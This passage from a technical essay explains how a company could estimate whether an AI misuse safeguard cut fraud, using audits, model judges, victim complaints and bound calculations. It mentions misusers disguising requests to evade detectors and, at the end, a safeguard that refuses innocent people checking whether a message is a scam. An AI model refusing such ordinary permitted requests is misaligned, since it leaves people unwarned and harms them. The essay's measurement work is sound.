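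If the true miss rate in the group with the safeguard is above 0.00032, more audits in that group will not settle whether the safeguard reduced misuse. This can happen even when the safeguard works well. Suppose the detector catches half of the misusers in each group, missing 800 without the safeguard and 480 with it. Misuse fell from 1,600 to 960, but w1 is 0.00048, which is above 0.00032.

The company then has to audit both groups and compare them, instead of assuming that the detector missed no misusers in the group without the safeguard. With about 24,500 audits in each group, it would have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that misuse fell. Reviewers would find around 20 misusers in one group and 12 in the other. The comparison also includes the 800 and 480 misusers that reviewers had already confirmed, so it can show a fall even though 20 and 12 look too similar to prove much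 on their own.

### Reading more of the risky accounts

Reviewers who read unflagged accounts spend almost all of their time on innocent people. The detector's score can reduce this waste because it distinguishes accounts just below the flagging threshold from those far below it.

Suppose there are 480 missed misusers among a million unflagged accounts, and 384 of them are among the 10,000 accounts with the highest scores. If reviewers read 10,000 accounts drawn at random from the whole million, they will find about five misusers, and the estimate of 480 will have a margin of error of about 430. If they instead read a random 1,650 from the high-scoring group and 8,350 from the rest, they will find about 64, and the margin will shrink to about 230. Matching that margin by sampling from the whole million would take about 35,000 audits. To keep the estimate unbiased, the reviewers count each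 misuser found in the high-scoring group as 6 and each one found in the rest as 119, because each audited account represents about that many accounts in its group.

Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest, where the risk score affects the chance that an item enters the sample but never counts as a label. Over a year of daily samples in three policy areas, the method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulations, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrower one, because a few items with low scores had too much weight in the estimate. When they made the score much worse at picking out violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed accurate. The score only has to separate groups with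 different rates, as long as items are drawn at random within each group. It doesn't have to be a realistic probability, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out for the confidence scores of language models.

However, oversampling high-scoring accounts does not reduce the 9,400 clean audits required. When reviewers find no misuse, the worst case is that all missed misusers have low scores, and only audits of low-scoring accounts can rule that out. This worst case is realistic because careful misusers try to look like everybody else.

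### Labels that don't record the group

A company may already have thousands of labelled accounts, perhaps from training the detector, but no record of whether the safeguard was on for them. Li (2026), in *Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies*, shows what can be learned from such data by using the proxy to link two datasets, rather than as a noisy substitute for the truth, as analysts usually do. Here the proxy is the flag, which the trial's logs record with each account's group and the labelled sample records with each account's true status.

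The two groups in the invented trial are equal in size and have 1,600 flagged accounts between them. If the labelled sample gives a pooled precision of 0.8 and a pooled miss rate of 0.0002, there are 1,280 misusers among the flagged accounts and about 400 among the unflagged ones. The company doesn't know how these misusers divide between the groups. The group with the safeguard has only 600 flags, so it can contain at most 600 of the 1,280 flagged misusers, and the other group can contain at most 1,000.

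| | Flagged misusers | Unflagged misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Total in both groups | 1,280 | 400 |
| Best case for the safeguard | 1,000 without, 280 with | 400 without, 0 with |
| Worst case for the safeguard | 680 without, 600 with | 0 without, 400 with |
| Change due to the safeguard | −720 to −80 | −400 to +400 |

Adding the two columns gives a change between −1,120 and +320 misusers per million, so the effect lies between about −0.0011 and +0.0003. These bounds are sharp because every division in between fits both datasets.

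The company can be sure that misuse fell only if there are fewer than 80 unflagged misusers in total, which means a pooled miss rate below 0.00004. Showing that would take about 75,000 audits that find no misuse, eight times as many as when reviewers know which accounts had the safeguard. Pooled precision also has to be above 75%. Below that, the flagged misusers alone could be split between the two groups in a way that makes the safeguard look harmful. Recording each audited account's group takes almost no effort and could make more than 65,000 reviews unnecessary.

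If the company can't recover the missing group labels, a more detailed proxy can narrow the bounds. Li notes that the proxy can be a score, or the outputs of several models, instead of a yes-or-no label. Suppose 1,200 of the flags have high scores and are all true misuse, 750 in the group without the safeguard and 450 in the group with it. The other 400 have lower scores and include only 80 misusers. Pooled precision is still 0.8, but now only those 80 misusers could belong to either group. The change among flagged misusers therefore lies between −380 and −220 instead of between −720 and −80, and about 27,000 clean audits would be enough to determine the sign. Characteristics that both datasets record, such as language or region, can narrow the bounds in the same way if the detector's accuracy varies with them.

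This method requires the labelled sample and the trial to represent the same population. Labels from before the trial don't meet this condition, because none of those accounts had the safeguard. The detector doesn't have to be accurate, or equally accurate in both groups, but a poor detector gives wide bounds.

Li's simulations show the danger of treating the proxy as the truth. In them, a classifier's label replaces an unseen explanatory variable in a regression. A standard test should reject the true values 5% of the time. With a classifier that was right 89% of the time, the test rejected them in 16% of runs with 500 observations and in 99.5% of runs with 10,000, because the larger sample reduced the uncertainty around a biased estimate. Li's own test, given equally large labelled samples, rejected them in fewer than 5% of runs at both sizes.

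### Audits by language models

A company may not be able to afford tens of thousands of human reviews, but a language model can do the reading for much less. Dobi and colleagues report that a model at Pinterest labels over a million items a day and costs about 95% less per label than human reviewers.

But a model that audits a random sample is another detector, with its own sensitivity and false-flag rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates both rates from cases that humans have also labelled, then uses them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the model's verdicts. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those two estimates, which an interval based on the model's verdicts alone would omit.

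Because this needs human labels anyway, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* asks whether it would be better to use them directly and ignore the model. When misuse is rare and the model can label an unlimited number of cases, its condition for preferring the model reduces to roughly

$$f < s\,(2s-1)\,p$$

Suppose 0.05% of unflagged accounts are misused and the model catches 90% of them. Using the model then gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 4 in 10,000 innocent accounts. By the 3/n rule, to show that the false-flag rate is that low, the company would need human labels on about 8,300 innocent accounts, none of them flagged by the model. Labeling them would be nearly as much work as the clean audit the model was supposed to replace.

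Human labels can be the better choice even when the outcome isn't rare. None of the seven judge models in the paper met the condition on a benchmark where people choose between two chatbots' answers, but a small model met it on an easier benchmark.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about the judge. It uses the human labels to compute a range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate and the error rates within those ranges that together best fit all the data. The ranges introduce some bias but make the estimate vary less when human labels are scarce. The method's average squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when it also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

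Their default ranges are 75% intervals, so there is only about a 56% chance that both contain their true rates. This is a reasonable trade-off for someone who wants the best single estimate. A company that wants bounds should use wider ranges and report every misuse rate consistent with them.

### When the correction stops working

A company might measure the model's accuracy in ordinary traffic and reuse the figures for both groups in the trial. Whether this works depends on which measures of accuracy it reuses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares corrections in simulations where the true rate differs between the labelled cases and the new ones. Methods that reused the model's precision or its average error became biased, while the correction based on sensitivity and the false-flag rate did not. The same problem can arise in a safeguard trial because a successful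 safeguard changes the misuse rate, which in turn changes the model's precision.

Sensitivity can change too. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judge models graded records of AI agents using the web. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, but a safeguard that makes users rephrase their requests also makes conversations longer, and so might lower sensitivity.

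Ameur and colleagues derive the bias that results. Let s and f be the model's rates where the company measured them, and s′ and f′ its rates in the group where the company applies the correction. The corrected misuse rate is then wrong by

$$\frac{p\,(s'-s)+(1-p)\,(f'-f)}{s-f}$$

Suppose there are no false flags, and sensitivity is 85% where the company measured it but only 45% with the safeguard. A safeguard that has no effect on misuse would then appear to have cut it by almost half.

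In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing a single pair of error rates biased the estimates by up to 24.5 percentage points and produced the wrong ranking in all 250 runs.

If the human labels don't cover some kind of traffic, the company can still calculate bounds. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, nobody has labelled the kind that makes up 20% of cases. The bounds on the success rate are 44.5% and 64.5%, and the true rate is 52.5%. Extrapolating from the labelled kinds gives 43.1%, which is outside the bounds. The width always equals the uncovered share unless the analyst adds assumptions. For misuse, even a gap of 0.1% of accounts, perhaps in a language that no reviewer reads, adds as many as 1,000 possible misusers per million accounts, which is more than the whole drop in flags.

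Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend testing whether the correction still works each time conditions change. They fit a judge model's scores to a small set of trusted labels, then collect a few new labels for each version of the system or each period. If the average gap between the trusted labels and the fitted scores clearly differs from zero, the analyst has to refit the scores or stop reporting absolute levels. In their experiment with 4,961 prompts, the fit still worked for three new versions of a chatbot but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one. That version's fitted scores were too high by 0.31 on average, which is a large error for scores like their example of 0.72.

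This test works much less well for misuse. With 1,000 labelled accounts per group, reviewers would expect to find at most one misuser among the unflagged accounts, so the test would pass almost regardless of what the model was doing.

### Combining model and human labels

It is safer to let the model label every account and to have humans check a random sample of its verdicts in each group. Suppose the model labels 2,000 of a million accounts as misuse. Reviewers check one in ten of those and find that 150 of the 200 are innocent. They also check one in a hundred of the rest and find 3 misusers among 9,980 accounts. The corrected total is

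$$2{,}000 - 10\times150 + 100\times3 = 800$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad, because each human correction counts in proportion to the number of accounts it represents. The model affects only its precision. Here the 3 missed misusers alone contribute a margin of error of about 340, so the company would still want to check more of the accounts that the model labeled innocent.

Ameur and colleagues recommend this method whenever there is a budget for human review. In their comparison of four agents, it kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with judges that are biased, make nearly the same errors, or all fail on the same 8% of cases. The method's intervals remained valid in all three tests, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.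 Agreement among several models cannot replace the human sample, because they can all miss the same misusers.

### Misuse that looks innocent

These calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth, but reviewers can recognise misuse only if it is visible in the transcript. If the user never reveals the purpose, the reviewers will miss the misuse, as the detector did.

The company can measure part of this problem by having testers get help with fraud under a pretext and mixing their accounts into the sample. If reviewers recognise only half of these accounts, the audit needs about 18,800 clean accounts instead of 9,400. But the testers may not know the pretexts that real misusers rely on, and if reviewers never see through a pretext, a larger sample won't reveal the misuse it hides.

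Hidden misuse does not bias the estimated effect if it is equally common in both groups. But a safeguard gives people a reason to hide their purpose, so hidden misuse may well be more common where the safeguard is on. Suppose reviewers find no misuse in 20,000 unflagged accounts from that group, which puts the rate of visible missed misuse below 0.00015. The conclusion that misuse fell then holds as long as the group with the safeguard has at most 170 more hidden misusers per million than the other group. Reviewers can't check this difference by reading more transcripts, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere, such as a complaint from a victim.

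## Combining classifier hits, user reports and other assumptions

Victims' complaints can expose misuse that looked innocent in the transcript, and can also show how much the detector misses. Suppose the company collects complaints from people who received fraudulent messages and searches its logs for the accounts behind those messages. In the group without the safeguard, reviewers confirm 600 misusers among the accounts the detector flagged and 100 among the accounts with complaints, and 40 of these accounts are on both lists.

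If the reviewers are right, the group contains at least 600 + 100 − 40 = 660 misusers. To estimate how many more are on neither list, the company can test the detector on the 100 misusers who drew complaints. It flagged 40 of them. If it also flags 40% of the other misusers, its 600 correct flags are 40% of the total, so the group contains 1,500 misusers, and 840 of them are on neither list.

Biologists count animals this way. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. The method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the two lists are independent, so that a misuser with a complaint is just as likely to have a flag as any other misuser. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces the formula for two lists to Petersen in 1896. With only 40 accounts on both lists, the estimate of 1,500 has a margin of error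 of about 350 even if the lists are independent.

### When the lists are not independent

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace independence with a limit on how strongly the lists depend on each other. They measure the dependence with an odds ratio. Here this is the odds that the detector flags a misuser with a complaint, divided by the odds that it flags one without. The detector flagged 40 of the misusers with complaints and missed 60. Among the rest, it flagged 560 and missed an unknown number, m. The odds ratio (OR) is therefore

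$$\text{OR} = \frac{40/60}{560/m} = \frac{m}{840}$$

so m is 840 times the odds ratio, and the total is

$$660 + 840 \times \text{OR}$$

| Odds ratio | Misusers in the group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,080 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,340 |
| 3 | 3,180 |
| 5 | 4,860 |

For fraud, an odds ratio above 1 seems more likely than one below 1. Someone who commits fraud every day gives the detector more to flag and reaches more people who might complain. A more careful person may disguise their requests so the detector misses them, and rewrite the answers before sending them so the company can't trace a complaint to the account. Sun and colleagues mention a similar problem in cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records both tend to capture the more severe cases. Reports from bystanders, such as colleagues who share a business account, are probably also positively associated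 with the detector's flags, because a person who hides misuse from colleagues is likely to hide it from the company too.

The odds ratio can also be below 1. If a company bans flagged accounts immediately, those accounts have less time to attract complaints. This can't happen in the invented trial, where nobody acts on flags until the end. The two lists may also cover different people, for example if the detector works best in English and most complaints come from countries where people write in other languages.

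The company can correct for differences like language if it records them. Suppose the counts divide as follows:

| Language | Detector | Complaints | Both | Estimated misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 490 | 60 | 35 | 840 |
| Other | 110 | 40 | 5 | 880 |
| Sum | 600 | 100 | 40 | 1,720 |

The single estimate of 1,500 was too low because both lists cover English speakers better. Analysing each language separately requires only that the lists are independent within each language. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* uses this kind of weaker assumption. But no log records how careful a misuser is, which is probably the trait that matters most.

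Data from two lists can't show whether the lists are independent, because every odds ratio fits the three observed counts perfectly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* makes this point about records of deaths at work in Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably also hears that it was work-related. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking a set of sources for dependence always requires one more source.

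Another option is to vary the assumed dependence between lists and see how much the estimates change. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this for two lists that are probably positively dependent, as is common in human rights work. The estimates hardly changed under slight dependence but changed considerably under strong dependence, though they stayed within an order of magnitude of the originals.

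### Referrals and false reports

Some accounts may be on both lists only because being on one got them added to the other. Suppose staff rerun the detector at a lower threshold whenever a complaint arrives, and 20 of the 40 shared accounts got their flags that way. Without those reruns, the detector would have flagged 580 misusers, including 20 of the 100 with complaints, and the estimate would be 2,900 instead of 1,500.

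Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from one net and counting them again in the next. They studied three lists of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine, drawn from drug treatment, arrests and probation. The lists contained 192,551 people in total. Courts and police refer people to treatment, so the lists overlap for reasons unrelated to the size of the population. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the highest figure, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a fourth list, from prisons, raised the estimate from the best-fitting model to 1.6 million. So a third or fourth source helps only if the analyst understands how being recorded by one source affects the chance of being recorded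 by another.

False reports can move the estimate in either direction. If nobody reviews the complaints and another 100 are about innocent accounts, perhaps because people mistook honest marketing for fraud, the estimate doubles from 1,500 to 600 × 200/40 = 3,000, because these accounts look like misusers the detector missed. If instead 40 innocent accounts appear on both lists, perhaps because they belong to firms that send staff fake scam messages as training, the estimate falls to 640 × 140/80 = 1,120. Missed matches raise the estimate. If the company fails to connect 10 of the 40 shared cases because the fraudsters used second accounts, the estimate becomes 600 × 100/30 = 2,000.

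*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* (McBurney, Kwong and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the error from false reports can be. The study combined case reports, laboratory tests and health-service records to estimate the number of whooping cough cases. A check of the cases that appeared only in doctors' billing codes found that 91% were false. Removing that percentage of the billing-only cases cut the estimate for people aged one and over from 132,528 to 20,490. A company should therefore check both its classifier hits and its user reports for false positives before using this method, especially the user reports, which take little effort to send.

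### Using two lists to compare the groups

Suppose reviewers in the group with the safeguard confirm 200 misusers among the detector's flags and 60 among the complaints, with 20 on both lists. If the lists are independent, this group has 200 × 60/20 = 600 misusers, compared with 1,500 in the group without the safeguard. That is 900 fewer misusers, give or take about 400.

This estimate allows the detector's accuracy to differ between the groups, because the complaints give separate estimates of its sensitivity, 40% without the safeguard and 33% with it. The company still needs a range for the dependence between detector flags and complaints in each group. If each odds ratio is between 1 and 3, there are 1,500 to 3,180 misusers without the safeguard and 600 to 1,320 with it, so the number of misusers fell by between 180 and 2,580. These bounds exclude zero, although sampling error could easily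 account for a fall of 180.

The conclusion that misuse fell would be wrong if the odds ratio were 1 without the safeguard and 3.5 with it. That would happen if 900 people reacted to the safeguard by hiding their misuse from both the detector and their victims. All the counts would stay the same, and there would still be 1,500 misusers.

### When several flags give an exact answer

Under stronger assumptions, the company can avoid spending time reviewing every flag and complaint. *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) proves that two imperfect proxies can determine the effect on an unobserved outcome. The proxies must be independent of each other and of the treatment, given the true outcome. In the trial, the detector and the complaints must therefore err independently, and each must be equally accurate in both groups.

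Suppose the raw counts per million accounts are:

| | Detector flags | Complaints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 1,000 | 200 | 36 |
| With the safeguard | 600 | 140 | 12 |

False flags and false complaints are both rare, so if they are independent, an innocent account almost never gets both, and nearly all accounts with both are true misuse. If flags and complaints are each as accurate in one group as in the other, the same share of misusers gets both in each group, and misuse fell in proportion to the number of accounts with both. That number fell from 36 to 12, so under these assumptions misuse fell by two thirds, although detector flags fell by only 40% and complaints by 30%.

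The company can also work out how many misusers there are. Let a be the detector's sensitivity minus its false-flag rate, b the same difference for complaints, N0 the number of misusers without the safeguard, and D the fall in that number. Then, to a close approximation,

$$aD = 400, \qquad bD = 60, \qquad ab\,N_0 = 36$$

Multiplying the first two equations gives abD² = 24,000, and dividing by the third gives D²/N0 = 667. Since D is two thirds of N0, there were 1,500 misusers without the safeguard and 500 with it. But the answer depends heavily on the overlaps, which are only 36 and 12 accounts, so the fall in misuse could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%.

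Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes*, remove the requirement of equal accuracy by adding another proxy. With three proxies that are independent given the true outcome, the treatment and any recorded traits, the effect has a single value even if the error rates differ between the groups. Counting the unknowns shows why each method needs the flags it does:

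| Data | Numbers the data provide | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two confirmed lists in one group | 3 | 3 (misuse rate, two sensitivities) |
| Two unreviewed flags in two groups, equal accuracy | 6 | 6 (two misuse rates, two sensitivities, two false-flag rates) |
| Three unreviewed flags in one group | 7 | 7 (misuse rate, three sensitivities, three false-flag rates) |

Besides having as many numbers as unknowns, the analyst needs each flag to do at least slightly better or worse than chance at telling misuse from innocent use. The algebra finds two hidden classes of account but doesn't determine which one is misuse, so the analyst also needs a reason for labeling them. Kuroki and Cai assume that the analyst knows which class is smaller, and this is easy to know for misuse. For Guo and colleagues, it is enough to know that misusers are more likely than innocent users to get one of the flags.

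Guo and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data in which all the variables were yes-or-no and the true effect was 0.59. Treating one proxy as the true outcome gave an estimate of 0.47, while their method was off by at most 0.002 on average. Its variance was about three times what it would have been if the true outcome were observed. In a harder simulation with three outcome levels, the variance was about 380 times as large with 200 observations and about five times as large with 500.

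Misuse would be even harder to estimate because it is so rare. If a third source, such as alerts from payment companies, also caught one misuser in 15, only about three of the 1,500 misusers would have all three flags, so a company with a million accounts per group would be estimating from a handful of cases.

### Misusers who avoid every flag

All of these exact answers fail if something hidden affects several flags at once. Suppose each group contains another 1,500 misusers who disguise their work so well that they never get a flag or a complaint. The counts don't change, so the calculation still gives 1,500 and 500 misusers, a fall of two thirds. But the true number fell from 3,000 to 2,000, or by one third. If the safeguard also led another 1,000 people to hide this well, misuse didn't fall at all.

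Adding a third flag doesn't solve the problem if the same people avoid it too. The method sorts accounts by how their flags occur together, so it puts people who avoid every flag in the innocent class. Its exact answer would then cover only the misuse that the flags can catch.

Independence is most credible when the sources rely on different kinds of evidence. A second classifier uses the same text as the first, so both may miss a disguised request. A bank's record of a fraudulent transfer doesn't depend on how the user phrased a request, although an experienced fraudster may be good at avoiding detection by both banks and classifiers.

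Kuroki and Cai also found that, without further assumptions, the true rate in either group could be anything from 0 to 1 when hidden causes link two proxies to each other and to the outcome. To show this, they listed every possible kind of person and worked out which mixtures would fit the data. The same method gives bounds under many other assumptions.

### Listing every possibility

Each account in the trial belongs to one of four types, depending on whether its user would misuse the system:

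| Type | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Never (N) | no | no |
| Stopped (S) | yes | no |
| Provoked (P) | no | yes |
| Always (A) | yes | yes |

The detector can also respond to an account in four ways. It might never flag the account (0), flag it only if it is misused (m), flag it only if it is innocent (i), or flag it either way (1). Combining the two lists gives 16 kinds of account. For example, x_Sm is the share of accounts that the safeguard stops and the detector flags only if they are misused.

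The company doesn't know any of the 16 shares, but they have to produce the flag rates it saw. Write x_•1 for the total share of accounts that the detector flags either way. The effect is the share of provoked accounts minus the share of stopped accounts, so the company has to minimise and then maximise

$$(x_{P0}+x_{Pm}+x_{Pi}+x_{P1}) - (x_{S0}+x_{Sm}+x_{Si}+x_{S1})$$

subject to

$$x_{\bullet 1}+x_{Sm}+x_{Am}+x_{Ni}+x_{Pi}=q_0=0.0010$$

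$$x_{\bullet 1}+x_{Pm}+x_{Am}+x_{Ni}+x_{Si}=q_1=0.0006$$

with all 16 shares at least zero and adding up to 1. The first equation adds up the accounts that get a flag without the safeguard, and the second adds up those that get one with it. Random assignment makes it reasonable to use the same 16 shares for both groups.

This is a linear program, meaning the objective and constraints contain only sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software finds the exact minimum and maximum. Every value in between is possible, so the bounds are sharp.

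The program already contains one substantial assumption, that the safeguard can change an account's flag only by changing whether the account is misused. Otherwise, each account would need separate flag responses with and without the safeguard. Even so, the minimum is −1 and the maximum is +1. The program does give some information, however. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$x_{Sm}+x_{Pi}-x_{Pm}-x_{Si}=0.0004$$

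The safeguard must therefore have stopped or provoked the users of at least 400 accounts per million, but the flags don't show which.

### A menu of assumptions

Finkelstein and colleagues ran into the same limit in their invented randomised trial. Their diagram had an arrow from the treatment to the true outcome, an arrow from the true outcome to the record, and a hidden cause that could affect both the true outcome and the record. Because the outcome had six levels, there were 36 combinations of potential outcomes and 46,656 possible patterns of recording. Multiplying these gives about 1.7 million unknowns, instead of 16.

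They then added assumptions from a menu, each of which becomes one or more linear constraints:

| Assumption | What it means for flags |
|---|---|
| At most a stated share of records are wrong | A ceiling on missed misusers and false flags together |
| Errors go in only one direction | For example, there are no false flags because reviewers have checked them all |
| Errors of the same size are equally likely | Nothing, because a yes-or-no record has only one size of error |
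| Smaller errors are more likely than larger ones | The detector is right at least half the time, for misusers as well as for innocent users |
| The treatment moves the outcome in only one direction | The safeguard never causes misuse |
| A higher outcome never lowers the record | Misuse never removes a flag |

An analyst can combine these without deriving a new formula each time. Here is what some of them do to the bounds in the invented trial, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

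| Assumption added | Change in misused accounts per million |
|---|---|
| The safeguard affects flags only through misuse | −1,000,000 to +1,000,000 |
| Misuse never removes a flag | −1,000,000 to +999,200 |
| The detector catches at least half of misusers in each group | −2,000 to +800 |
| The safeguard never causes misuse | −2,000 to −400 |

The assumption that the detector catches at least half of misusers narrows the bounds the most, but is also one of the hardest to defend. Finkelstein and colleagues note that an analyst can loosen any constraint gradually to see how much the answer depends on it.

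### Misuse falls at least as much as flags

The limit of −400 can be derived without software. If the safeguard never causes misuse and affects flags only through misuse, and if misuse never removes a flag, then misuse falls by at least as much as flags do.

To prove this, take an account that would get a flag without the safeguard but not with it. The safeguard changed the flag, so it must have changed whether the account was misused. It never causes misuse, so the account must have been misused without the safeguard and not with it. Every account that loses its flag is therefore a case of prevented misuse. No account gains a flag, because the safeguard can only turn misuse into innocent use, and that never adds one. The number of accounts that lose their flags is therefore exactly the fall in flags, 400 per million. Misuse fell by at least that much, and by more if the safeguard also stopped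 people whom the detector would have missed. In the notation of the trial,

$$p_1-p_0 \le q_1-q_0 = -0.0004$$

The sign of this result comes from the assumption that the safeguard never causes misuse, and the flags affect only the size. Without that assumption, the third row of the table still allows an increase of 800 accounts.

The limit does not depend on the assumption that misuse never removes a flag. If some accounts gained flags, more than 400 others would have to lose them to produce a net fall of 400. The assumption only rules out a rise in flags, so a company that saw flags rise would know that at least one of the three assumptions was wrong.

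Evasion violates the assumption that the safeguard affects flags only through misuse. If evasion could have removed flags from up to 100 accounts per million, we can still prove that misuse fell by at least 300 per million, but if it could have removed them from up to 400, we can't prove that misuse fell at all.

The proof works for any record that meets the conditions, including a combination of records. In the raw counts from the two-flag example, 1,164 accounts had a flag or a complaint without the safeguard and 728 had one with it. Misuse therefore fell by at least 436 per million, slightly more than the limit from the detector alone. The company could also use the fall in complaints (60) or in accounts with both (24), but those limits are weaker. With two flags, the full linear program has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 unknowns. Kuroki and Cai solved it under similar assumptions, and their lower limit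 on the misuse rate without the safeguard is the largest of these four falls. Two of the four falls use only one proxy, so a single proxy does give information under these assumptions, contrary to Kuroki and Cai's remark that it would give none.

### When one linear program is enough

Some reasonable assumptions don't fit into a linear program because they multiply two unknowns. If the detector and the complaints are independent given misuse, the chance that a misuser gets both is the product of two unknown sensitivities. If the assumption is equal accuracy, the number of correct flags is an unknown sensitivity multiplied by an unknown misuse rate. Finkelstein and colleagues solved one such case by hand. For the rest, they suggest dropping the independence assumptions that create these products, which gives valid bounds that may be wider than necessary.

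Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works out when a single linear program gives sharp bounds. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows for direct effects and marks which variables share hidden causes. Those hidden causes join the variables into clusters. If each cluster has at most two hidden causes, one program gives sharp bounds for every possible table of data exactly when the diagram and the question pass three tests:

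- Any cluster that the question doesn't involve has to be flexible enough to produce any data consistent with the arrows, so that leaving it out loses nothing.
- Each cluster that remains has to be a single variable without hidden causes, or have one hidden cause, or have two of which one reaches every variable with an arrow pointing to it.
- The quantity of interest must not multiply unknown probabilities from different clusters, unless the data already determine all but one of them.

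Bellot also released a Python package, partialid, that checks these conditions and calculates the bounds. In an example about job training, half of the people had training. Those with both training and a job made up 35% of the total, and those with a job but no training made up 20%. The question is what share would have a job if everyone had training:

| Assumptions | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Training comes before employment | 35% to 85% |
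| Training never costs anyone a job | 55% to 85% |
| People who chose training would do at least as well with it as the others | 35% to 70% |
| Both of the last two | 55% to 70% |

The partialid package labels each result to show whether the bounds are proven sharp, and reports when the assumptions contradict the data. For assumptions that require multiplying unknowns, it may return a wider range without that guarantee. Bellot compared it with Autobounds, an earlier package that handles more general problems, on six small examples. Both gave the same bounds, but partialid took at most 14 milliseconds, while Autobounds took between half a second and 25 seconds. The difference matters little for 16 unknowns, but could matter to a company that wants to include language, customer type and several flags.

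Bellot proves the criterion for diagrams in which the data record every variable, so a company has to be careful about applying it to misuse, which is unrecorded. The package accepts questions about unrecorded variables, but the theorem doesn't by itself guarantee that the answer is sharp. This isn't a problem for the program with 16 unknowns, because the equations show directly that it is linear. The package also treats the flag rates as exact unless the user asks for a confidence interval. The company would need one whenever its bounds depend on a few dozen accounts with both a flag and a complaint.

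## From misuse to harm in the world

Even if the company knew the exact misuse rate, it wouldn't know how many people lost money. A user who got help with fraud still has to act on it, perhaps by sending a message the model wrote, and somebody has to fall for it. The steps are the user's attempt, the model's help, the use of that help and the resulting harm, and the company's logs end after the second step.

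Suppose that, without the earlier example's safeguard, which stops 800 of 2,000 misusers, 100 of the 2,000 would defraud someone. If the 800 are typical, the safeguard prevents 40 of the 100 frauds. If they are crude misusers of whom only 1% would have succeeded, it prevents 8. The 800 could also account for all 100 frauds, or none. So even if the company knows that misuse fell by exactly 40%, harm may have fallen by anything from 0 to 100%. These figures assume that nobody the safeguard stops finds another way to commit fraud.

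### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an early or convenient outcome that stands in for the one they care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition under which an outcome is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. In practice, he required that the surrogate predict the true outcome, and that the treatment make no further difference to the true outcome once the surrogate is known.

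For a safeguard, let h be the share of misused accounts that lead to harm and g the share of other accounts that do. Prentice's condition holds if h and g differ from each other but are each the same with and without the safeguard. The harm rate in either group is then g + (h − g)p, and subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\text{effect on harm} = (h-g)\,(p_1-p_0)$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a detector that is equally accurate in both groups, with harm in place of flags. If misuse makes harm more likely, harm falls when misuse falls.

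Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows why the condition is hard to meet. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers left out were rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis faced the same risk of dying whether or not they had been screened. A company that defines misuse has the same difficulty. If it counts only users who got a complete scam script, it leaves out those who assembled one from harmless-looking pieces. If it counts any help, a user who got one answer counts as much as a user who got ten, and the safeguard changes how many of each there are.

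Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that misuse tracks harm when the safeguard is a blocking classifier might not apply to identity checks.

When the condition fails, even the estimated direction of the effect can be wrong. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a well-known case in which regulators approved a drug because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that are more common in people who later die of heart problems. Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate and a better surrogate goes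 with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A safeguard could do the same by refusing innocent people. Suppose that it also blocks 5,000 users who paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is a scam, and that 1% of them then lose money that a straight answer would have saved:

| Per million accounts | Misused accounts | Victims of misuse | Victims who got no warning | All victims |
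|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| With the safeguard | 1,200 | 60 | 50 | 110 |

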